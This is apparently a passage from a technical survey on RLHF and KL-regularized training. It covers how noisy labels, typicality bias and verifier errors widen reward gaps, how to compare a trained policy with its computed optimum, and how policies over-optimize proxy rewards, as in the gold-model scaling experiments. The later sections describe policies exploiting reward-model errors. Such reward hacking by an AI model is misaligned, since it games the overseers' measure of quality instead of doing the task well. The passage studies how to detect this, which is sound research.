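Annotators who have no tie option must also choose between equally good answers. If they choose at random, this only adds to the chance error. If they fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer, they create a reward gap that doesn't shrink with more labels. For example, if 55% of votes go to the longer of two equally good answers, the gap is 0.20.

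Very small samples can also produce unanimous votes by chance. Three annotators choosing between two equally good jokes will all pick the same one a quarter of the time, and a single annotator's vote is always unanimous. No finite reward gap fits a unanimous vote best. A gap of 3 gives each observed vote a probability of 95%, a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%, and the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), crediting Azar and colleagues, argues that as the gap goes to infinity, the optimal policy's probability for the losing response goes to zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because an unlimited reward outweighs a penalty with any finite β.

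The argument applies most directly to DPO, which fits the policy itself to the labels. A separate reward model shares its weights across many prompts and trains for a limited number of steps, so its reward gaps stay finite. It can still be far too confident about pairs with few labels.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the reward with the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1. The loss, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it, is

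(β·log(π(y_w)/π0(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π0(y_l)) − 1/2)²

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. If a fraction q of annotators prefer the first of two responses, minimizing this loss changes their log-ratio by (q − 1/2)/β, compared with log(q/(1 − q))/β under Bradley–Terry. At β = 0.05, a 55–45 split multiplies the ratio by 2.7 instead of 55. For a unanimous pair the multiplier is about 22,000 instead of infinity. IPO therefore removes the unbounded case, and in a synthetic experiment that the survey describes, it could avoid overfitting where DPO did not. But at a small β it still turns one chance label into a near-certain choice.

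Training can also limit the reward model's margins. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to reward-model training that keeps fitted preference probabilities away from 0 and 1. The paper describes this as preventing over-optimization of the reward model, which here refers to overconfident fitting. A policy could still exploit the resulting bounded scores.

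### Averaging people who disagree

Two responses can also be tied because people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that disagreement between annotators often reflects their individual perspectives, not just noise. According to the paper, a reward model should score such pairs equally or give one response only a small advantage. Standard reward models instead favour one response decisively, so a policy trained on those scores serves only one group.

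*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains how Bradley–Terry fitting settles disagreements. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random candidate. The score therefore depends on which other responses are in the comparison set.

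Suppose annotators split evenly between jokes A and B, 90% of them prefer A to a third joke C, and only 60% prefer B to C. If every pair comes up equally often, the best fit puts A's reward 0.44 above B's. At β = 0.05, this gap multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 7,000, even though annotators have no overall preference between the two. Adding a paraphrase of C widens the gap to 0.71 without any change in annotators' opinions, because A's larger margin over C now counts twice. Halpern and colleagues note that such near-duplicates are common, because developers sample candidates from models that often repeat the same answer in different words.

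Whether the gap between A and B is an error depends on the definition of V. If V measures how widely people accept a joke, A may deserve its higher score. If V is the result of a direct comparison, the two are tied and the gap comes from C. An investigator has to define V before calling the choice noise-driven.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. A 51–49 split then gets the same label as a 100–0 split, so the fitted reward gap is again unbounded, even with a hundred annotators.

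Disagreement can also be a problem when the reward model represents it correctly. Zhang and colleagues cite Xiao and co-authors (2024), who found that KL-regularized optimization amplifies majority-style responses. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the policy virtually ignores what a minority prefers. The earlier pair of jokes with 55% and 45% support is an example, since the optimal policy at β = 0.05 produces the majority's joke 98% of the time. This narrowing comes from a real reward gap, not from noise. The objection is that a policy serving everyone should keep something closer to 55 and 45.

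### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues propose a bias that would affect almost every preference dataset. Psychological studies find that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may prefer the more typical of two equally good responses. The paper measures typicality by the log-probability of the response under a base model and writes the reward as

r(x, y) = V(x, y) + α·log π0(y|x) + ε(x)

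where α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^γ·exp(V(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When α is above zero, the optimum raises the reference ratio between equally good responses to the power γ instead of preserving it, which favours the responses that were already most likely. Training a model on its own confidence has an effect of the same form, but here the confidence enters through people's labels.

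To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether a difference in typicality predicted which response people rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its partner had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered α to between 0.46 and 0.49.

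The regression behind these estimates used the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole response. Using α = 0.57 directly in the formula with β = 0.05 gives γ = 12.4. If π0 produced one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other, the optimum would then produce it about 5,400 times as often. If annotators respond to the average, however, α has to be divided by the number of tokens. For two 20-token jokes, γ is then 1.57 and the ratio rises only from 2 to about 3. For two 200-token answers, γ is about 1.06.

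The bias may still decide many near ties, because whole responses usually differ in probability by much more than a factor of two. An odds ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35, which is larger than the error of 0.2 in the first example. At β = 0.05, that gap multiplies the probability ratio of two otherwise equal responses by about 1,100. So the correction weakens the case for the large exponent more than the case for typicality as a tiebreaker.

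A more serious concern is that the effect may not be a bias. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as the true quality, but two correct answers can differ in clarity, organization or relevance. Clear, well-organized text may also be more probable under a base model. If so, part of α belongs to V, and some of the sharpening is warranted. The regression can't separate bias from real differences in quality because correctness is its only measure of quality.

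The same paper also tested four datasets with five smaller base models, and the preferred response was the more likely one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This comparison doesn't adjust for quality, and GPT-4 provided the preferences in one dataset, so it is weaker evidence about human annotators than the HelpSteer result. Neither analysis measures how much of a trained model's narrowing comes from typicality. Zhang and colleagues say that mode collapse could occur even with a perfect reward model, but they mean one that reproduces the annotators' preferences perfectly, including their bias, so in the notation used here r would still differ from V.

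### How reward models score near ties

Testing reward models on near ties requires many ratings of the same responses. Jiang and colleagues collected them for 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for mottos and metaphors. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the two responses in each of 10 pairs, for a total of 31,250 annotations. The researchers measured how closely the average human ratings matched scores from six highly ranked reward models, 56 language models and four language models used as judges.

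The correlations dropped substantially among responses of similar quality and among those on which annotators disagreed most. To select similar responses, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low ratings. For paired responses, they kept the pairs that the most annotators had called similar. Other ways of selecting the subsets gave consistent results.

Some of the drop in correlation is unavoidable because the ratings vary less. If a model's score equals the human rating plus an independent error with the same standard deviation as the ratings, the correlation is 0.71. Keeping only responses whose ratings have half that standard deviation lowers it to 0.45, even though the errors are the same size. The results therefore suggest that errors on near ties are large compared with the differences in quality, which is enough for amplification, but they don't show that the errors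 are larger there than elsewhere.

Correlation also doesn't establish calibration. When a calibrated reward model predicts a 60% preference, it is right 60% of the time, so a calibration check would directly measure the size of the model's reward gaps. Their size matters to a developer at least as much as their order, because ranking two near-tied jokes wrongly by 0.001 does little harm unless β is tiny.

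### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier should produce exact ties, since every correct solution earns 1, but real verifiers make errors too. A test suite can miss a bug or reject a correct program because its output has an unexpected format. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this noise training can tolerate. Their answer depends on Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR

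where TPR is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. A verifier that passes 80% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5.

Rad and colleagues model training with GRPO, without a KL penalty, as competition between types of solution. If p is the total probability of wrong solutions, it changes at a rate proportional to −J·p²(1 − p)²/σ(p), where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. The direction of change therefore depends only on the sign of J. Wrong solutions die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative, while at zero p stays the same on average. Noise that leaves J positive changes how long training takes but not where it ends. To test this, they added artificial noise to the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python programming. Validation accuracy rose when J was positive and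 fell when it was negative.

With a KL penalty, noise also changes the end point. If each check makes a fresh random error, the average reward is TPR for a correct solution and FPR for a wrong one. The optimal policy then raises the log-odds of a correct solution by J/β instead of 1/β. For a reference policy that is right 10% of the time and β = 0.5, a J of 0.5 lowers the optimal policy's accuracy from 45% to 23%, the same effect as doubling β.

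Verifier errors that vary randomly from run to run are also less harmful than errors that repeat. A test suite that misses a particular bug will probably miss it every time. Suppose half of the reference policy's solutions are correct, and the verifier always accepts the same 80% of the correct ones and the same 30% of the wrong ones. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy keeps all the solutions that pass, and only 73% of those are correct (0.40 out of 0.55). It also loses the correct solutions that the verifier rejects. J is 0.5 here too, so you can't tell from J alone whether the noise will average out. An investigator has to run the verifier on the same solutions more than once and inspect those it consistently gets wrong.

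Rad and colleagues' model also produces narrowing without any noise. Among correct solutions, the one that starts with the highest probability eventually dominates, even though all of them earn the same reward. Typicality bias also favours the response that was most likely under the reference policy, so finding that a policy has converged on that response doesn't show whether typicality bias or coverage loss from the training dynamics caused it.

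### Checking the choice with retrained reward models

If a preference rests on chance, a reward model trained again should often reverse it. The check below tests this without retraining the policy.

1. Choose prompts on which the policy has narrowed. For each one, take the output it now favours and several good alternatives sampled from π0. Treat paraphrases as one output, but judge this by reading. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas exceeded an embedding similarity of 0.8.
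2. Train several new reward models with different random seeds, and give each a different resample of the preference data. Changing only the seed leaves every model with the same accidental majorities, so it misses the error from too few labels.
3. For each pair of outputs, compute the score gap under every new model, then the mean and standard deviation of the gap. If the models use different score scales, put them on a common one first.
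4. Compare both figures with β, and count how often the new models favour the policy's choice.

The original reward model should not be part of the average, since the policy has settled on its outputs partly because of that model's errors. If twenty jokes are equally good, the one that scores highest under the original model will be, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the group mean. Under a new model with independent errors, that joke will on average score no higher than the rest. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found a similar effect in practice. Policies became highly tuned to the reward model that trained them, and disagreement between reward models tended to grow during training.

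| Mean gap | Standard deviation of the gap | β | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The preference is stable, because it is correct or because the models share a bias. |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | The choice is probably noise-driven. About 40% of new models would reverse it. |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 | The reward can't explain a confident choice, so the cause is probably in training. |

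In the last case, even a gap of 0.45, two standard deviations above the mean, would change the ratio by a factor of only 1.6.

A single prompt seldom shows whether a preference is real. If two outputs are tied, five new models will all favour the same one about 6% of the time by chance, and ten will do so about 0.2% of the time. Pooling many prompts is usually more informative. If every choice were a coin flip, new models would agree with the policy about half the time. An agreement rate of 70% would be consistent with, for example, 40% stable preferences and 60% coin flips, or with small real differences that noise sometimes reverses.

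In a reward-model ensemble, the number of models matters less than how different they are. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates reward variance from ten models and interprets their disagreement as meaningful variation in learned preferences. But the ensemble has only 20,480 trainable parameters, about 2,000 in each model's output head. Because the models share nearly everything else, they will share most of their errors, so their disagreement probably understates the total error.

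### Bias that every retrained model shares

Agreement between reward models shows that a preference is reproducible, but the models may all have learned the same mistake. If annotators favour typical text, every model trained on their labels will learn to favour it. The standard deviation of the gap will be small, and the check will classify the choice as stable. Resampling the labels doesn't help, because each resample contains the same bias.

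Reward models can also share errors because they share pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* compared reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with ones from different pretraining seeds. Those that shared a pretraining seed with the model used to rank outputs overestimated the true reward of its top choice, and larger models didn't remove the gap. Using a different pretrained model for some of the new reward models therefore makes the check stronger. Using labels from different annotators also helps, although models trained on similar web text and annotators with similar habits may still agree for the wrong reasons.

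Metaphors about time are a possible example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for one and reported two groups of responses, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found a river in 80.5% of 750 responses, with the rest spread across many less common images. In a set of responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% involved weaving.

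If each developer's reward model had broken the tie at random, different models would probably have settled on different metaphors. The agreement suggests a common cause, and Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible reasons for the similarity between models. But a river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither group had a usable sample of human responses to compare with. The models may have inherited a bias, or their choices may be about the same as people's. In either case, retraining a reward model on the same kind of data would likely lead to the river again, so deciding whether the river should be preferred requires a new judgment of quality.

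### When a noise-driven choice matters

A noise-driven choice between outputs is harmless when they are equally good for everyone and each user needs only one. For example, no user is worse off if a policy always uses the same one of two equally clear sentences to name the South African president. Changing the training to restore the other sentence could introduce new problems.

The same choice reduces coverage when people need several outputs, or when different outputs suit different people. Suppose half of all users would rate answer A at 5 and answer B at 1, and the other half would do the reverse. Both answers average 3, so always giving A doesn't lower the average true reward. But half of the users then get an answer they would rate at 1 every time they ask. The reward model learns from the average, which doesn't reflect this loss.

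Exploitation begins when errors in the reward outweigh real differences in quality often enough to stop or reverse the average improvement. Searching more candidates turns up larger errors. With the independent errors from the first example, the largest overestimate is about 0.26 among twenty responses and about 0.69 among a million. With a million candidates, a response that is 0.5 worse can therefore win on some prompts, although errors unrelated to quality don't lower average quality. Errors that grow as the policy moves toward unusual text are a greater danger, and the rising disagreement in *Helping or Herding?* suggests that this can happen.

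Scoring several checkpoints with the retrained models can give an early sign of this change. If the original model's average score keeps rising well beyond the error in its gaps while the retrained models' average stays flat, the policy is probably fitting errors specific to the original model. If both rise together, quality may be improving, or the policy may be exploiting a bias that all the models share.

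## Comparing the trained policy with its computed optimum

Retraining the reward model shows whether the preferences behind a narrowed policy are stable, but not whether the policy narrowed more than those preferences justify. To check this, one can compare the trained policy with the reward-tilted optimum for the same reference policy π0, proxy reward r and KL weight β. If the policy is much narrower than the optimum, the extra narrowing comes from training rather than the stated objective, and is not by itself exploitation.

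### Reweighting samples from the reference policy

Samples from π0 are enough to estimate the optimum. For each prompt:

1. Draw N responses from π0 at the training temperature, without cutting off unlikely tokens.
2. Score them with exactly the reward that training used, including any length penalty or rescaling.
3. Give each response the weight exp(r/β). The average weight estimates Z, and a response's weight divided by the total is its share of the optimum.
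4. Use the shares to compute the optimum's average reward, its KL divergence from π0, which is E[r]/β − log Z, and its diversity.
5. Sample the trained policy on the same prompt and measure the same quantities.

Two policies can have equal entropy and still favor different responses, so it also helps to compute the KL divergence of the trained policy π from the optimum. This divergence is log Z − E[r]/β + KL(π‖π0), by the identity in Dymetman's uniqueness proof, where E[r] is the trained policy's average reward.

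For example, suppose ten samples from π0 contain four kinds of coffee joke, and jokes of the same kind earn the same reward.

| Joke | Samples | Reward | Share of the optimum at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | 4 | 1.0 | 40.5% | 6.7% |
| Espresso | 3 | 0.8 | 20.4% | 0.7% |
| Latte in therapy | 2 | 0.9 | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| Sad coffee | 1 | 1.4 | 22.5% | 91.4% |
| Effective sample size | | | 8.4 | 1.2 |

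At β = 0.5, each mugging joke has a weight of e², or 7.4, the sad-coffee joke has a weight of 16.4, and log Z is 1.987. If the trained policy always tells the mugging joke, and each kind of joke is treated as one output, the policy's divergence from π0 is log(1/0.4), or 0.916. Its distance from the optimum is therefore 1.987 − 2 + 0.916, or about 0.90 nats. The optimum keeps all four jokes and earns slightly more reward, 1.03 against 1.00, so the objective doesn't explain the collapse to one kind of joke.

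At β = 0.1, the estimated optimum produces the sad-coffee joke 91% of the time, but this estimate depends on a single sample. A joke with a 10% chance under π0 is missing from ten samples 35% of the time, and without the sad-coffee joke, the same calculation would give the mugging joke a probability of 78%. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how evenly the weight is spread across the N samples. It equals N when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight.

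Small samples therefore tend to make the estimated optimum look too narrow. When one weight dominates, the estimate looks collapsed even if the real optimum is not, and an investigator may accept narrowing caused by training as legitimate. An effective sample size below ten is too small to support any conclusion about diversity.

### How many samples it takes

The optimum's KL divergence from π0 is the average of log(π_λ(y)/π0(y)) over responses sampled from the optimum. A typical response is therefore about exp(KL) times as likely under the optimum as under π0, and finding one takes about exp(KL) samples from π0. With pass/fail rewards and a small β, exp(KL) is the average number of samples from π0 per success. If π0 passes 1% of the time, the divergence approaches log 100, which corresponds to 100 samples per passing response.

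The estimated divergence also cannot exceed log N, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. An estimate close to log N is a sign that N is too small.

In practice, exp(KL) is closer to the minimum number of samples needed, because some of the optimum's responses are much rarer under π0 than others. If rewards under π0 follow a normal distribution, the effective sample size is about N·exp(−2·KL). The table also includes best-of-n sampling, a comparison that takes less compute and is explained below.

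| KL of the optimum (nats) | Samples per typical response | Samples for an effective size of 100, normal rewards | n that gives best-of-n the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 40,000 | 54 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.2 million | 400 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 49 billion | 60,000 |

Roitman's healthy range for a training run is 3 to 10 nats, so direct reweighting is practical only near the bottom of that range. There are several ways around this:

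- **Use a larger β.** The optimum's average reward and divergence both rise as β falls, so a reliable estimate at a larger β gives a lower limit for each. One can also look for the β at which the optimum earns the same average reward as the trained policy. Dymetman shows that no policy with that average reward has a smaller divergence from π0, and any excess equals the trained policy's distance from this matched optimum. For example, raising a pass rate from 50% to 90% requires only 0.37 nats. If the trained policy has a divergence of 2.5, the other 2.13 nats did nothing for its pass rate.
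- **Choose prompts with short answers.** If the prompt asks for the name of a US state, π0's probability for each of the fifty answers can be computed directly, so no sampling is necessary.
- **Group responses by answer or idea.** The share of a group is the sum of its members' shares. This works well when the reward depends mostly on the final answer, but a group that never appears in the samples is still missing.
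- **Check individual responses.** At the optimum, log(π(y)/π0(y)) − r(y)/β is the same for every response. If it is −2 for one joke and −9 for another, the policy has cut the second joke's probability relative to the first by a factor of e⁷, about 1,100, beyond what the objective calls for. This check works at any divergence, but it should include responses from π0, because the trained policy's own samples won't contain what it has dropped.

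Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When there are no ties, a response that beats a fraction u of π0's responses becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, and ties can only lower it. Best-of-10 therefore has a divergence of at most 1.40 nats, and best-of-100 at most 3.62.

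Best-of-n is a good comparison, though not the optimum itself, because it selects for the same reward without changing the model's weights. Suppose best-of-16 gets the same average proxy reward as the trained policy. If twenty best-of-16 outputs contain twelve different jokes and twenty policy outputs contain only one, the policy could have reached that reward with less narrowing. If the best-of-16 outputs are just as repetitive, selection by this reward is enough to produce the narrowing.

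### The β that the run actually used

The comparison depends on β, but the value in the configuration file may not match the KL penalty that training applied. Training code can't compute the KL divergence exactly, so it estimates it token by token from sampled responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) studies two common estimators, K1, which is log(π/π0), and K3, which is π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π). Both give the correct divergence on average, but training follows the gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate is correct.

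Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. Adding it to the loss ignores that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. For K1, the remaining gradient is zero on average, so the run behaves as if β were 0, apart from added noise. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on competition mathematics, training became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unstable at three of the four β values they tried.

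Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, and only when the model trains on fresh samples from its current policy. GRPO popularized K3 in the loss, which trained stably in experiments but has a biased gradient. At each token, this gradient pushes the policy as a forward KL penalty would, but on text sampled from the policy itself, so neither of the earlier formulas for the optimum describes its target exactly.

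Resetting the reference policy during training can also change the effective β. If a run reaches its optimum, resets the reference to the current policy and then reaches the new optimum at the same β, the final policy is the original π0 tilted at β/2. When the effective β is uncertain, matching on average reward is safer because it doesn't use the configured value.

### Why training overshoots

A model may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman compares the objective for two policies under a pass/fail reward. The difference between their scores is the difference in pass rate minus β times the difference in KL divergence. When β is small, even a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a large loss of diversity. A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct response, but keeping all the correct responses in their original proportions requires coordinated choices at every token.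 If the model can't do this, a small β favors a policy that produces a few safe outputs.

His toy experiment has 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The reference policy passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to one of them. By β = 0.01, its entropy had fallen to 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the reference policy conditioned on passing.

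The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. A bigram policy that always passes can produce at most three different sequences, because each middle token must lead to one fixed last token, which must also be the first. This explains the fall from nine passing sequences to three. But the model could have kept all three repeating sequences with a perfect pass rate and a lower KL divergence than a policy that produces only one. That would have scored higher on the objective, so the fall from three to one came from gradient ascent converging to a worse solution.

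Dymetman's other results support this reading. A larger model that could represent the optimum exactly also collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy, but starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. He suggests that the steep early gain in pass rate pushes the policy toward one response before it can approach the optimum.

Preserving coverage can also lower accuracy in a limited model. The bigram policy that best covers the passing sequences, as measured by forward KL, passes only 39% of the time. It keeps much more variety than the collapsed policies but loses nearly all the improvement in accuracy.

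Training can also separate equally good responses when the model has no such limits. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* studies a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. If p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward, then

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

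Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and wrong answers have the remaining 50%. Both correct answers have the same advantage, but the first gets a larger update because it is more likely. As training follows the equation, the first answer's share of the total probability on correct answers rises from 60% to about 83% when accuracy reaches 99%, and to 97% when accuracy reaches 99.99%. The reward-tilted optimum would keep that share at 60%.

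The paper calls this collapse inevitable and describes the growth of the ratio as exponential, which overstates the speed for tied answers. Their advantage shrinks toward zero as accuracy rises, so they separate ever more slowly, and a run that stops early can keep much of its variety. The paper also claims that KL regularization makes no difference to the result, but the equation contains no KL term. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward its value under π0, but the pull is weak for an answer that has become rare because the gradient multiplies it by the answer's probability. An answer that becomes rare early can therefore stay rare for a long time, even when the optimum would restore it.

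Real training estimates the gradient from a small group of samples, so chance adds to this effect. An answer with a 2% probability is missing from a group of 16 samples about 72% of the time. When two answers are tied, whichever appears more often by chance gains a small lead, and later updates enlarge it. This probably explains why GX-Chen and colleagues' model, asked for either 1 or 2, nearly always settled on a single number.

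The paper demonstrates the effect in a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both destinations early in training, but by the end it went to the first nearly 100% of the time. An exact optimum that spread probability evenly over the routes would have gone to the first destination five times as often as the second.

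The same paper trained language models on puzzles with many valid answers and counted how many of those answers sampling recovered. On a task that involved reconstructing three-dimensional structures, GRPO with a KL penalty recovered 32% of them. Scaling each reward by the inverse of the answer's frequency raised this to 90%. The gap shows that the model could represent far more of the answers than GRPO kept, but it doesn't directly measure overshoot, because the changed reward has a different optimum.

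### Forward KL and strategy collapse in recent runs

Reverse KL hardly penalizes a policy for leaving answers out. Suppose π0 gives two answers equally often and the trained policy π gives one of them 99.9% of the time. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), is 0.69 nats, and the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), is 2.76. At 99.9999%, the reverse KL is still 0.69, but the forward KL rises to 6.2.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both reverse and forward KL during training in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on new problems peaked, made that checkpoint the reference policy, and continued training for 100 steps at several values of the KL weight β. Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less. At values up to 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline on AIME24, a set of competition problems. At β = 1, the penalty stopped the decline but also kept the model from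 learning.

The main runs used K3 in the loss, so they are not a clean test of a reverse KL penalty. But Huang, Wu and colleagues report the same pattern with another estimator, whose gradient is unbiased according to earlier work they cite. The decline looks more like overfitting than over-optimization, which is their term for it, because the reward checks answers the same way in training and validation.

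Logging the forward KL is useful, but a high value isn't evidence of overshoot without knowing the optimum's forward KL, which is log Z − E0[r]/β. Here E0 is the average over samples from π0, so the samples used for reweighting can also be used to estimate both terms.

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report a more abrupt failure. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two related algorithms, and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In all five setups, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped suddenly. They attribute the drop to the loss of strategies, which they define as groups of solutions that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. Solutions to the same problem did tend to change together in this way when they used the same mathematical method. In their theory, training concentrates each prompt's probability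 on one strategy, but solving varied problems requires keeping several, so accuracy eventually drops.

The drop across so many setups is good evidence that training can damage a policy even when the reward is a verifier. The evidence that the loss of strategies causes the drop is less direct, because the theory rests on idealized assumptions. This explanation does fit one exception, a multiple-choice science test on which strategies can concentrate without accuracy collapsing. Huang, Xu and Li explain that a test with only four possible answers per question doesn't require many strategies.

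They also prove that a KL penalty can't prevent concentration when one strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. This theorem describes the optimum itself, not training that overshoots it. It may also overstate how sharp the optimum is under pass/fail rewards. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. If each strategy's reward is its average success rate, the optimum at β = 0.01 multiplies their probability ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But the actual objective rewards individual responses, and its optimum keeps the successful responses from both strategies. This multiplies the ratio by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. A policy that has dropped the second strategy has therefore sharpened far beyond this optimum.

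A policy can also keep its variety because it hasn't reached the optimum. In the theorem-proving experiments of Kruszewski and colleagues, the starting model proved more theorems than the GRPO model when each had 16 attempts per theorem, and on one theorem the GRPO model gave 16 identical proofs. That run had β = 0, so it had no unique optimum. A run with β = 0.1 improved on fewer theorems, but only three that the starting model could prove became unsolvable. The exact optimum at β = 0.1 would succeed 99.5% of the time on any theorem that the starting model proves once in a hundred attempts. No method in the study exceeded about 72% on single attempts at unseen theorems, though success there also depends on generalization, so a proper check would require the training theorems. The variety in the β = 0.1 run may owe as much to incomplete optimization as to the KL penalty.

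### Interpreting the comparison

No policy can score higher on the objective than the optimum, so the true distance can't be negative. If the calculated distance is clearly negative, either the estimate of Z is too low or the calculation uses the wrong reward, β or reference policy. A low estimate probably means the samples from π0 missed the best responses. The comparison can't support any conclusion until someone fixes the error.

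If the policy is clearly narrower than a well-estimated optimum, training caused the extra narrowing. It could come from the model's limits, a bias toward likely answers or chance in sampling, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. Kruszewski and colleagues leave the same question open about their own results. They suggest raising their parameter α gradually, so that training favors coverage first and precision later. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, training dynamics matter. If not, the model's limits are the more likely explanation.

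A policy that is narrower than its computed optimum can also be exploiting the reward by concentrating on responses that the reward model overrates, so the reward still needs checking.

A policy that is more varied than the optimum either hasn't finished optimizing or has an effective penalty stronger than the configured β. More training at the same settings would probably narrow it further, and its current diversity is weak evidence of what the objective favors. The policy may already be exploiting the reward, since the true reward can start to fall well before the policy reaches its optimum.

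If the policy matches the optimum, the narrowing comes from π0, r and β, not from an optimization error. We can't infer from the match whether r is right, because the optimum doesn't depend on the true reward.

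## Measuring whether true quality still rises with the reward

A policy can match its computed optimum and still exploit the reward. Checking for this directly requires scoring the policy's outputs with an independent evaluator and seeing whether those scores still rise with the proxy reward r. One can compare checkpoints saved during training or several responses from one policy.

### The gold-model experiments

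Using human ratings to track the true reward V throughout a training run would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies.

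In general, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is √KL(π‖π0) and R is the gain in gold score over the reference policy, the results closely followed

- R = d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formulas also imply how soon the whole gain disappears. Under best-of-n this happens at 4 times the KL of the peak, and under reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. A training run that peaks at 10 nats would be back where it started at about 74.

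The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

With larger proxies, the gold score declined later and more gently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, roughly ten times as much by Lambert's estimate, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other. The two methods look more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score.

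Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton added one and varied its weight, β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Like early stopping, the penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of gold score against KL. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score. This makes sense, because the reward-tilted optimum earns the highest possible proxy reward for its KL, and the extra proxy reward need not improve true quality. The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, a large β doesn't by itself make a run trustworthy, and one still has to check where on the curve the run stopped.

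### What later studies add

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the curve fit with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so the policies were exploiting more than length.

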